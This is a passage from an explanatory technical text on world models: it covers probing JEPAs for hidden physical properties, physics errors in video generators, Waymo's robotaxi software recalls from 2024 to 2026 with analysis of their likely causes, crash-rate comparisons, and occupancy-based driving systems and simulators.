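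Hristov and colleagues also used separate scenes to set a threshold above which an event would count as impossible. This threshold wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible videos, including every one in which the ball came to rest on a solid platform. In another test, a smaller V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error on a single repeated frame than on the original video, even though the repeated frame contains no motion. Changing the colours throughout a clip lowered the error.

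Training can make a model's prediction error distinguish more sharply between a change in an object's position and a change of colour. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) compares two small JEPAs that also receive an agent's actions. In a simulated pair of rooms, LeWorldModel's error was only 1.3 times as high when an object jumped to another place as when something changed colour. This ratio was 7.5 for the other model, which learned from pairs of futures that started in the same state and differed only in the action taken. The second model's ratio was also higher on two other tasks, but by less: 3.4 compared with 2.5, and 3.0 compared with 1.9.

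### Physics in generated videos

Video generators offer a more direct test, because anyone can watch what they predict. Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained generators on videos of simple moving and colliding objects, and found that the generators imitated similar cases from training instead of applying a general law. Such a generator's predictions can look perfect for collisions close to the ones it trained on, but they are unreliable when the speeds or sizes lie outside that range, as with the networks that continued curves in a straight line beyond their training data.

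Current commercial generators train on far more varied video, but they still make many physical errors. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (October 2026) sets 40 tasks in mechanics, optics, fluids, heat and other areas. Each task gives the generator a starting frame and a description. The evaluation then measures physical quantities in the resulting video, whereas many earlier tests asked another AI model whether the video looked right. The best of eight generators scored 57.76 out of 100, which is an average of composite scores, not the percentage of videos that were correct.

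Generators have particular trouble with events in which different physical laws matter one after another. When a ball rolls off a table and hits a second ball, for example, it has to leave the table at the speed it was rolling, and its speed at the collision has to reflect the fall. *Apple-π* (2026) reports that video models do worse on cases like this than on cases with gravity, momentum or inertia alone. It also reports that they do worse on real scenes than on simulated ones, even though the laws are the same.

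Video generators may carry some physical information that their videos fail to show. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, probes on three video generators did about as well on IntPhys 2 as probes on networks built to produce representations. Neither set of probes did well, however, so the results give little evidence of hidden physical knowledge in complex scenes.

### Objects that look identical but behave differently

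Most of these tests concern things a viewer can see. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied causes that no single frame shows, like whether a bag holds cement. In their simulated environment, PokeWorld, a robot finger pushes an object whose mass, drag and stiffness vary between episodes while its appearance stays the same.

Each property affects a different part of the motion:

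- *Mass* m determines how much a push of a given strength changes the object's speed.
- *Drag* γ determines how quickly a gliding object slows down. Its speed after t seconds is its starting speed times e^(−γt), whatever its mass. After one second, an object with the lowest drag in PokeWorld (0.5) keeps 61% of its speed, and one with the highest (4) keeps about 2%.
- *Stiffness* k determines how hard the object presses back on contact. The force is k·d^(3/2), where d is how far the finger presses in. Stiffness strongly affects the peak force but barely changes the object's path.

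Tan and colleagues trained small JEPAs on 4,000 episodes. All received images and the finger's commands and predicted future representations. Some also received touch and the finger's position and speed, and some had to predict these signals. The table shows how well a linear probe could read each property during episodes of contact. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

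| Extra inputs | Extra prediction targets | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Finger motion and touch | None | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| None | Finger motion | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| None | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Finger motion and touch | Finger motion and touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| *Network trained directly on the properties, with all inputs* | | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

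Giving a network touch as an input did not make stiffness easier to read from it, but training a network to predict touch made stiffness readable, even when the network never received touch as an input. The last row shows that the signals contained much more information than could be read from the JEPAs. More flexible probes did no better than linear ones.

The explanation suggested earlier for the bag applies here too. The best prediction under squared error is the average outcome given what the network represents, so representing a property lowers the error only if the property shifts that average. Stiffness barely changes future images but changes the peak force a lot. As Tan and colleagues reduced the weight given to moments of contact in the touch error, the stiffness score fell from 0.49 to 0.31, then 0.10, and finally zero.

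A network trained to reconstruct images, without touch data, did no better, scoring −0.01 for stiffness and 0.08 for drag. Predicting representations instead of pixels therefore can't be the only reason models lose information about stiffness and drag.

How far ahead a network predicts also affects how much it learns about an object's speed. Speed makes little difference to the next frame but a large difference to the frame sixteen steps later. In one set-up, networks that predicted only the next step scored 0.30 for speed, and networks that also predicted 4 and 16 steps ahead scored 0.64.

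The same pattern appeared in recordings of real robots. In an untrained network that received images, arm position and force, a probe could read the current force with a score of 0.91. The score fell to −0.16 after training to predict only future representations, but was 0.88 when the training targets also included force and arm position. In this case, training without those added targets removed information about force or made it harder to read.

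### Readable drag and usable drag

Tan and colleagues tested whether the JEPAs used a property by comparing its effect on the network's forecast with its effect on the real outcome. A ratio of 1 means that the forecast changes by the right amount, and 0 means that the property has no effect on the forecast. For gliding objects, the network with all the inputs and targets had a ratio of 1.04 for drag, although a probe could read drag from it only moderately well. Anyone relying on the probe would have underestimated how well the network predicted glides.

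Conversely, a probe could read drag almost perfectly from a network trained with extra targets tied to each property, yet the network predicted that objects with more drag would glide further. This goes beyond Belinkov's warning that a network may not use the information a probe finds, because this network's predictions did depend on drag, but in the wrong direction.

For mass, those extra targets raised the readable score from 0.10 to 0.48 at the moment before a push. The predicted effect of the push, compared with no push, still depended on mass only about a quarter as much as it should, and its error didn't fall. The researchers then kept the rest of the network fixed and trained a new final part on the difference that a push makes to the object's movement. This cut the error in the predicted effect from 0.34 to 0.19, where 1 is the error of a network that predicts no effect at all.

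PokeWorld has only two dimensions and three hidden properties, and its networks have about five million parameters, so larger video models may retain more information about hidden properties. But the experiment is a good reason not to assume that they do. A network that must choose between braking and driving on should be trained and tested on what each action changes.

### When a JEPA must recover the hidden causes

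Unlabelled inputs alone can't determine the hidden causes, as the swirled cloud of points illustrated, but video also shows which frames come from nearby moments. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proved that this extra information can be enough to determine them. LeJEPA is a simple JEPA with no separate predictor. It gives two related views similar representations, and it prevents collapse by requiring the representations as a whole to follow a bell-curve distribution with equal spread in every direction.

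The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The N hidden causes z are independent, and each follows a bell curve.
- Between the two views, every cause drifts in the same way, z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)·η, where η is fresh bell-curve noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how similar the views are.
- The representation has exactly N numbers.
- Training reaches the best possible result on unlimited data.

Under these assumptions, the representation must equal Qz, where Q is a rotation or a reflection.

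The proof splits each number in the representation into a part that is linear in z, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with shares w₁, w₂, w₃ … of the variance. The correlation between the two views is

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

If ρ is 0.9, the correlation between the two views is 0.9 for a linear part, 0.81 for a quadratic part and 0.73 for a cubic part. Any curvature therefore makes the two views less alike and raises the training error. The swirl meets the bell-curve requirement because it leaves the cloud round, but its curvature raises the training error.

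Klindt and colleagues also proved that, among worlds whose causes are independent and drift with added noise, the bell curve is the only distribution with this guarantee. The older unmixing methods that Ahuja and colleagues used need causes that do not follow bell curves.

Real hidden causes probably do not satisfy these conditions. When objects collide, for example, the motion of each depends on the other, so they are not independent. Klindt and colleagues tested a milder violation on pictures of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles at random from bell curves, the angles explained up to 95% of the variation in the representation. When the pictures came from an agent moving the same arm towards goals, the angles never explained more than half. Random behaviour gave better training data than purposeful behaviour, as it did with Othello games and taxi routes,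 and Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data that resemble a random walk.

Follow-up work has relaxed some of the conditions. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) deals with causes that wrap around, such as viewing directions and joint angles, and argues that the shape imposed on the representation should match the shape of the causes. *DSReg* (2026) aims to recover each cause separately, whereas LeJEPA may leave them mixed by a rotation.

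The requirement of exactly N numbers also matters, because nobody knows how many hidden causes a street has. In simulations with eight causes and a smaller representation, the network kept as many causes as the representation could fit and recovered the rest poorly. It is not yet known which causes a network keeps.

Like the theorems on labels, the guarantee doesn't cover causes that the input doesn't reveal, such as the mass of a PokeWorld object when the input is a single frame. It also doesn't cover the effects of actions. Kori and Russo point out that LeJEPA doesn't by itself specify which variables are causal or what an action would change, and Klindt and colleagues agree that a system would still have to learn the effects of actions separately.

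## Waymo's recalls from 2024 to 2026

Tan and colleagues could set an object's mass in PokeWorld and measure how much that changed a network's forecast. Outsiders can't run this test on a Waymo robotaxi on a public road, but they can read the reports Waymo must file with the government when its cars malfunction.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. When it recalls its software over a safety defect, it files a report with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describing the defect, the events that led to the recall and the remedy. Waymo owns all the cars and updates them itself, so they don't go back to a garage. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones 13 times* covers the June 2026 recall. Two more followed in November,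 bringing the total to eight.

These filings describe the cars' behaviour, not their internal representations. Waymo entered "NR", for "not reported", in the field for the cause of the defect in its first three filings and left that field blank in the next three, although its descriptions of the defects sometimes explain part of the cause. The last column of this table is therefore an inference from what the cars did and what Waymo changed.

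| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy | Failure that the evidence best supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Hit a pickup towed at an angle | Software, finished January 2024 | Hidden relation (towing) |
| June 2024 | 672 | Hit a utility pole | Software and maps, finished June 2024 | Hidden property (hardness) |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains and gates | Software, finished December 2024 | Unrecognised object, or poor decision about a recognised one |
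| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on while a school bus was stopped | Software, finished November 2025; NHTSA is checking whether it worked | Poor decision about something recognised |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Drove into a flooded lane | Limits on where and when cars drive, pending a final remedy | Poor decision about something recognised |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Software, finished June 2026 | Unrecognised object, poor decision, or both |
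| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | None yet; cars stay off freeways | Unclear |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Stopped obeying an officer who was out of sight | Software, finished 6 November 2026 | State that persists out of sight |

The number of vehicles recalled is a poor measure of how serious a defect was. Nearly every recall covered all the driverless cars that Waymo had on the road with the affected software, so the tenfold rise mostly reflects the growth of the fleet.

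### A pickup towed at an angle

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along a center turn lane. It was pulling a pickup backwards, at an angle that left the pickup sticking out into the next lane to the right. A Waymo came up behind in that lane, and its front left corner hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

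According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software could wrongly predict the motion of a towed vehicle whose rearmost axle was steered to one side. The pickup was facing backwards, so that axle was presumably its front one. Because the wheels on it were turned, the pickup stayed at an angle instead of swinging in behind the tow truck.

A simple calculation shows how such a prediction could go wrong. Suppose the tow truck is travelling at 10 metres per second and the pickup is angled 20 degrees to the road, with its trailing end in the Waymo's lane. A predictor that assumes vehicles move along their own length would expect the pickup to move sideways at

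10 × sin 20° ≈ 3.4 metres per second

towards the tow truck's lane, and so to be out of the Waymo's way within about a second. Its real sideways speed is zero, because it goes wherever the tow truck goes. Waymo has not published what its software predicted, and there are other possibilities. The software may have expected vehicles in a turning lane to turn, for example.

More accurate labels would not have helped here. "Tow truck" and "pickup" can both be correct while the forecast is wrong, because the connection between the two vehicles determines how the pickup moves. The software may have represented that connection and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Waymo describes the defect as limited to towed vehicles that stay at an angle instead of following directly behind, which suggests that ordinary towing caused less trouble.

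Either way, the pickup's recent path was good evidence of where it would go next. Once it had moved straight down the road for a few seconds while sitting at an angle, the right forecast was that it would continue to do so. Uber's software discarded this kind of evidence when a label changed. Waymo does not explain how much weight its software gave to the pickup's path.

Two cars made the same mistake about the same truck, so a momentary sensor fault is unlikely. Waymo quickly released a software update, rolled it out to the whole fleet between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024, and filed the recall on 16 February after several discussions with NHTSA.

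### A pole with a low damage score

The next recall is the closest match to the bag of cement. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it drove into a wooden utility pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold for this to happen:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the car's map had no hard road edge between the pole and the surface the car could drive on.
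- The perception system had given the pole a "low damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else stood near the pole that the car would have avoided anyway.

Waymo does not define the damage score, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do, high for a concrete block and low for a plastic bag. So Waymo's engineers had already given the system a number for a hidden property, as well as labels. The system must also have detected the pole in order to score it, and the failure occurred because the score was wrong.

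Many poles stand behind a kerb, which a map can record as a hard edge, or beside other things that a car avoids. A car could pass thousands of these poles safely even if it scored every one as harmless, so its safe record would not be evidence that it represented poles as hard. The kerb works like a shortcut in an image classifier, a cue that normally goes with the right answer but was missing in the alley.

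Waymo updated the software to improve its response to poles and similar permanent objects, and added the missing hard edges to its maps. All 672 cars had both changes by 6 June, before Waymo filed the recall. The new edges keep a car away from a pole even if the damage score stays low, so a fall in collisions with poles would not show that the system had become better at judging hardness. To test that, Waymo would have to remove the map edge and check the score.

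### Chains and gates

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, none of which injured anyone. NHTSA had asked about seven of them, which happened between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more from 2024. Waymo attributed the collisions to how the software detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS [automated driving system] responded to the detection." This explanation does not identify which collisions had which cause.

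Both explanations are plausible for a chain. Suppose that a lidar scanner's beams are 0.1 degrees apart. At 30 metres, the gap between neighbouring beams is 30 × tan 0.1° ≈ 0.05 metres, so a chain 2 centimetres thick will return few points, and software may discard them as noise. Software that does detect the chain might still treat it as something light that the car can push aside, which would be the same kind of error as with the pole. A chain fills hardly any of the gap it closes. It matters because it is fastened at both ends and because somebody put it there to keep vehicles out.

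NHTSA opened an investigation on 13 May 2024. Waymo says it was already working on the problem by then, and that a software release of 7 November 2024 "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions, though it gives no figures. The release reached the last cars on 26 December. The latest of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December, when some cars may still have been running the old version. Waymo filed the recall in May 2025, more than four months after finishing the update.

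### School buses and a misread intention

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and stay stopped until the lights stop flashing and the arm is retracted. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for the bus and then drove on too early.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The cars had long had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After the release, but not before, the software sometimes concluded that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and it moved the car on.

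The car was yielding to the bus, so the software had clearly recognised it, which is why the table lists a poor decision. But the decision also depended on a hidden cause, the driver's intention, which is not visible in an image. The driver of a school bus with its stop arm out does not normally intend to leave. The software estimated this intention wrongly and applied a rule that would have been reasonable if the estimate had been right.

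The remedy changed the decision. The software no longer puts getting out of the way above staying still for a bus with its lights flashing or its arm out. A rule like this produces the right behaviour even when the estimate of the bus's intention remains wrong, so it works around the representation without necessarily improving it. (Waymo also mentions other improvements around school buses, without describing them.)

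The recall covered 3,067 cars. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour, from 25 September to 14 November 2025, and of no collisions. It pointed out that the cars' sensors for detecting and avoiding people still worked while the cars drove past buses. This is only partly reassuring, because the sensors can't detect a child who is hidden by a bus and about to step out from in front of it.

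Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025. Before the recall, the school district in Austin, Texas, had complained that earlier updates were not working. *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, in Transport Topics, quotes the district's letter. The letter describes a video of a Waymo passing a stopped bus just after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

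NHTSA also questioned whether the remedy had worked, and on 6 November 2026 it opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars. According to The Machine Record (2026), a public register of incidents involving robots, the agency said that most of the reported incidents came after 17 November 2025.

That shows that the violations did not stop, but it doesn't by itself show that the update was useless. The faulty release had been in wide use for about 9 weeks before the remedy was complete, and the inquiry opened about 50 weeks after. If, to use invented numbers, there were 12 incidents in the first period and 13 in the second, most would have come after the remedy, but the weekly rate would have fallen by about 80%. The rate per mile would have fallen even more if the fleet was driving more miles each week.

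The later incidents may also have other causes. In its earlier investigation, NHTSA asked Waymo about any case in which a car passed an extended stop arm or a bus that was preparing to load or unload, doing so, or finishing. That would include cars that failed to detect the stop arm as well as cars that detected it but proceeded. Waymo described only the second problem in its recall.

### Water that the car had detected

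The flood recall is the clearest case of a car making a poor decision about something it had recognised. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". This happened in San Antonio during extreme weather, according to a Reuters report on the insurance news site Claims Journal (2026).

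Water depth is a hidden cause, since 10 centimetres and 60 centimetres can look much the same from above. This case differs from the bag of cement because the software had flagged the water as possibly too deep, and the car slowed down. In Chalmers's terms, the system both had the information and used it, though badly. Slowing down makes sense for a pothole of unknown depth, because it reduces damage to the wheel and gives the sensors a little more time, but it does not make deep water passable.

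Waymo says the defect occurs only on roads with higher speed limits. The software may have required more certainty before stopping there because stopping is more dangerous on a fast road, where another vehicle may hit the car from behind. If so, the harms were weighted wrongly. With the harms from the bag example, 100 units for the bad outcome and 1 for braking, a car should stop once the chance of deep water passes 1%. Even if stopping on a fast road did 10 units of harm, the threshold would be only 10%.

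On the same day, before better software was ready, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to bar all 3,791 cars from places and conditions where they were likely to meet a flooded high-speed road. In its reply to the recall, NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and required an amended report describing it. The restrictions are a sound precaution, but they depend on predicting where floods will be, and they do not change how a car would decide if it met a flood like the one in San Antonio.

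### Cones, closed ramps and freeways

Waymo's recall over closed roads came later. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where work was under way. Transport Topics reported in *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* that nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing, though The Next Web mentions that one passenger expected to die and that Waymo offered them three free rides.

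Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the behaviour to prioritising the avoidance of other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. It states that the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the signs. The cause is less clear for the Bay Area cars. A car might have driven between the cones to avoid a hazard it rated as more dangerous, in which case it may have recognised that the cones marked a construction zone.

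It may also have recognised each cone without understanding that together they closed the lane. Cones are small and soft, and on a freeway the gaps between them are often wide enough for a car. A row of cones is a boundary only because drivers understand that somebody placed it there to keep them out. A system could label every cone correctly, avoid hitting any of them, and still drive through a gap into the area where people are working.

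Waymo described the remedy only in general terms when it first filed the recall on 17 June, but gave more detail in the 2 July version. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight against other hazards, and slows the car when it may already be inside one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone. These changes suggest that the company had found faults both in how its cars recognised the zones and in how they decided what to do. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, and every driverless car had the update by 29 June.

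The problem came back, with eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The California Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, saying they "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* relays the department's account of the incidents that led to the ban, in which three cars drove into construction zones near Burlingame and a fourth tried to get past a Highway Patrol car.

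The fourth incident involved a *rolling road block*. As Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back while somebody clears debris or a crash further on. The Waymo tried to overtake and briefly used the shoulder before the police blocked it. Everything the car needed to avoid a collision was in view, but the officer's purpose and the reason for the road block were not. Hogan recalls being puzzled by his first road block and simply staying behind the police car, since the officer probably didn't want to be overtaken. A human driver can get this right without a rule for the situation, from a rough idea of what the officer is trying to do.

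Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide on 18 November and filed two recalls the next day. One covers cars that may enter a closed freeway lane and continue along it. At the end of November the company was still working on a remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. It reported no collisions or injuries. Waymo has not said publicly whether the cars failed to recognise closures or recognised them and went in anyway, so the table leaves the cause open.

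According to Rivers, each of the two recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. The Machine Record mentions a report of 3,871 vehicles, the same number as in June.

### An order that outlasts the view of the officer

The second November recall concerns police and other emergency staff who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers's article describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo completed a software update on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

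This is a failure of object permanence, but for an order rather than an object. If an officer holds up a hand and a passing lorry then blocks the view, the order still applies. A system that works out its instructions afresh from each frame would detect no officer and no signal, and might go back to following the traffic light.

Keeping track of the officer's order takes only a simple calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance in any second that the officer changes the order. After 3 seconds with the officer out of sight, the chance that the original order stood throughout is 0.95³ ≈ 86%, and a careful driver would wait. After a minute, the chance is about 5%, and the driver should creep forward and look again. The system therefore needs to remember the order and estimate how long such orders last.

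The software may also have stored the order but dropped it after a fixed time, in which case the designers chose the wrong limit, or it may have kept the order but given a green light priority. Waymo could test these explanations by replaying the recorded approach in its simulator with the lorry removed. If the car then stayed stopped, the blocked view caused the error, and engineers could look for the point at which the order disappeared from the system's internal state.

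Three of the eight recalls fit a missing or mistaken hidden cause fairly well: the towing connection, the hardness of the pole and the officer's order. The school bus case fits partly, because of the misread intention. The flood case does not fit, and there is too little public evidence to judge the barriers and the freeway closures.

### Crash rates against human drivers

Waymo's published figures strongly suggest that its cars are safer than ordinary ones, despite eight recalls in under three years. The company says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Rivers repeats in reporting the November recalls.

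Comparisons like this divide the number of crashes by the miles driven and compare the result with a human benchmark. The benchmark is hard to set because people do not report every minor crash to the police, whereas Waymo has to report even light contacts, and an average for all US roads would include rural highways where its taxis never go. In a 2025 study from Waymo, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues therefore compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with police-reported human crashes on surface streets in the same areas, and corrected for unreported injuries. They found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse.

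Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo had 2 claims for bodily injury and 9 for property damage, while human drivers would have had about 26 and 78 over the same distance. Insurance claims depend on who was at fault and don't rely on a company's own description of a crash. But Waymo's staff were among the researchers, so the study is not fully independent.

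The gap is large enough that moderate errors in the benchmark would not remove it. The evidence is weaker for fatal crashes, which are rare. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so average human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one fatal crash in 56.7 million miles. Both studies also use data from before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public, so they can't establish whether it was safe on freeways.

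Good crash rates don't conflict with the recalls, because a recall can address behavior that hasn't caused a collision. The eight recalls involve about 20 reported collisions, 16 of them with chains and gates. The incidents with school buses, construction zones and closed lanes involved no collisions, so they don't affect crash rates.

An average can also hide a rare condition in which a system does badly. Suppose that a driverless car has a tenth of the human crash rate on 99.9% of its miles and 20 times the human rate on the other 0.1%, and that human drivers crash equally often on both. Its overall rate is then

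0.999 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 20 ≈ 0.12

of the human one, or 88% fewer crashes. Passengers would still be much safer in the driverless car on average. A road crew working behind a line of cones would be exposed to the 0.1%, and the crew can't choose which cars come past.

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers when it considers recalls. Before deciding on the December 2025 recall, its safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses, though Waymo's filing includes no figures. Regulators have not treated a good average record as enough. California imposed its ban because of a repeated hazard to construction workers, although no collision was reported in any of the closed-lane incidents. NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

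## Driving systems that predict occupied space and future scenes

Uber's software stopped using a pedestrian's past positions whenever it changed her label, and a Waymo car hit a pole it had detected but scored as harmless. Several newer designs depend less on labels. Some estimate which parts of the surrounding space are occupied, some predict what the car's sensors will record next, and some learn to drive directly from recordings of human drivers.

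### Space divided into cells

An occupancy network divides the space around the car into small boxes called *voxels* and estimates whether each one is filled. *Occ3D* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) provides a standard version of the task, built on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. Its grid covers 80 by 80 metres of ground to a height of 6.4 metres and contains 640,000 voxels, each 0.4 metres on each side. Each voxel is free, occupied or unobserved. Occupied voxels also get one of 16 class names or, if none fits, "general object".

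Older systems draw a box around each object that belongs to a named category. Datasets of such boxes often leave out things like rubbish bins, and a box around a digger can miss its arm. An occupancy grid can include both the bins and the arm.

*Scene as Occupancy* (Sima, Tong and colleagues, 2023) added a velocity for each occupied voxel in the grid, so a planner can predict where an object will move without knowing what it is. In Tempe, a prediction of that kind would have given the car enough time to brake normally, because it would have shown that the pedestrian was going to enter the car's lane.

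The training data for these grids still rely on human work, because Tian and colleagues used annotators' boxes and class names to combine lidar scans from different moments. Agro, Sykora and colleagues (2024), in *UnO*, did without labels. When a lidar pulse returns from a surface, the space between the scanner and the surface must be empty, and the space just behind the surface must be filled. Agro and colleagues counted the first 10 centimetres behind it as filled. Their network receives past scans and estimates f(q), the probability that a point q = (x, y, z, t) is filled, for times up to three seconds ahead. Later scans supply the answers, and training minimises the average of

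−log f(q) for filled points and −log(1 − f(q)) for empty ones.

The network isn't given the scanner's position in those later scans. A parked van may be visible from the other side by then, so the network does best by predicting the whole van, not just the surface in view. The researchers' pictures show it doing this, and also spreading its prediction over two lanes when a vehicle might change lane. This is reasonable evidence that the network represents a hidden cause, the full shape of an object, although nobody edited the network's representation of that shape to see whether the forecast changed.

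### Objects without a name, and properties without a shape

Predicting occupancy doesn't guarantee that a car will notice an unfamiliar object. *LOC* (Gao, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a network trained on a fixed list of classes may assign an unknown object's voxels to a familiar class or mark them as free space. The second error is much worse, because the planner may then steer the car into the object.

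Gao and colleagues found that training the network on several classes worked better than dropping the classes and training it only to tell filled space from free space, even for unknown objects. They kept the class names and added a second output that compares each voxel with written descriptions such as "a car in a scene". The system marks a voxel as unknown if the average confidence of the two outputs is low.

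*Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2025) tests for the same weakness by adding artificial anomalies to driving scenes, and *ProOOD* (2026) links it to the small number of training examples for rare classes.

Even a perfect grid would leave out much of what mattered in Waymo's recalls:

| In the road | What the grid contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Empty bag or bag of cement | The same few filled voxels | Weight |
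| Utility pole | A narrow filled column | Hardness |
| Row of cones | Small filled patches with free gaps | That the lane is closed |
| Officer with a raised hand | A filled column about as tall as a person | The order to stop |
| School bus with its stop arm out | A large, stationary block | The legal duty to stop |

A planner that treated every filled voxel as solid would have avoided the pole, but it would also brake for every empty bag. Thin objects are a problem too. A chain 2 centimetres thick that crosses a 40-centimetre voxel fills about 0.2% of it, so to register the chain, the network has to mark the voxel as filled when almost all of it is air.

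### Measuring errors by their effect on the plan

Researchers usually score perception by counting the objects a system finds. If the system misses one of 50 objects around a car, it has found 98% of them, whether the missing one is a parked car 60 metres behind or a pedestrian directly ahead.

A network can have a low average error in forecasting lidar points and still be poor at predicting traffic, because most of the points come from the road, walls and other background. Agro and colleagues trained one version of UnO on equal numbers of filled and empty points, and another on points spread evenly along the lidar beams, which are mostly empty. Their errors in forecasting nearby lidar points were almost the same, at 0.83 and 0.84 on the same scale. After further training on 100 labelled frames, however, the first version scored 52.3% at predicting where vehicles would be, and the second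 scored 43.6%.

An alternative is to run the same planner twice, once on the true scene and once on the system's estimate of it, and measure how much the plan changes. Jonah Philion and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind in 2020. If p is the planner's probability for each action given the true scene, and q its probability given the estimate, the error is

Σ p log(p / q), summed over the possible actions.

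Suppose the planner, given the true scene, brakes with probability 0.9 and drives on with probability 0.1. If the system misses the pedestrian ahead, the probabilities become 0.05 and 0.95, and the error is 0.9 ln(0.9 / 0.05) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / 0.95) ≈ 2.4. Missing the parked car behind doesn't change the plan, so the error is zero.

This measure is only as good as the planner. Uber's planner ignored objects labelled "other" unless they were directly in the car's path, so the measure would not have counted a failure to detect one at the side of the road as an error.

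Sima and colleagues counted collisions in the planned paths. Their planner turns every filled cell into a 1 and every empty cell into a 0, then chooses among sampled paths by safety, comfort and progress. Planning from occupancy produced 15% to 58% fewer collisions than planning from boxes or from a flat map of the scene. The conversion to 1s and 0s removes the class names before the planner compares paths, so the improvement probably came from better information about where things were. Some of it may come from including background objects that boxes leave out. The test used recordings from nuScenes, so nothing in the scene could react to the planned path.

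### Simulated traffic that reacts

Testing a whole driving system on recordings causes the same problem. Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026) gives an example from Baidu, which runs robotaxis in China. After a software update, a car changes lanes a second earlier than it did in the recording. Real drivers would adjust, but the recorded vehicles keep to their old paths, so the test no longer shows much about how the car would perform on the road. Baidu says it drives each new version more than 700,000 kilometres with a safety operator before carrying passengers, so a simulator that reacts properly would save a lot of driving. It could also include situations too dangerous to stage.

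Several companies now use learned world models to simulate driving. Waymo's 2026 World Model adapts Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive worlds, to produce camera and lidar data. Engineers can control it through the car's actions, the scene's layout or written instructions. GAIA-1 and GAIA-2, from the British company Wayve, generate driving video from a description of the scene and the car's actions. Wayve's GAIA-4 starts from a recorded drive and can let some road users react to the car while everything else follows the recording.

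*BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, 2026), a project by Nvidia and the Korean university KAIST, is meant to make the reactions more realistic. From one camera image, it generates two matching videos, one from the driver's viewpoint and one as a simple map seen from above. The map's scale is constant and vehicles rarely overlap on it, whereas in the driver's view distance is hard to judge and vehicles hide one another.

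To simulate a chosen manoeuvre, the system shifts and rotates its latest map to show how the scene would look if only the car moved. The network then predicts how everything else moves. With this method, the car in the generated video strayed from the requested path by 3.8 metres on average, compared with 5.9 metres for a similar system that generated only the driver's view.

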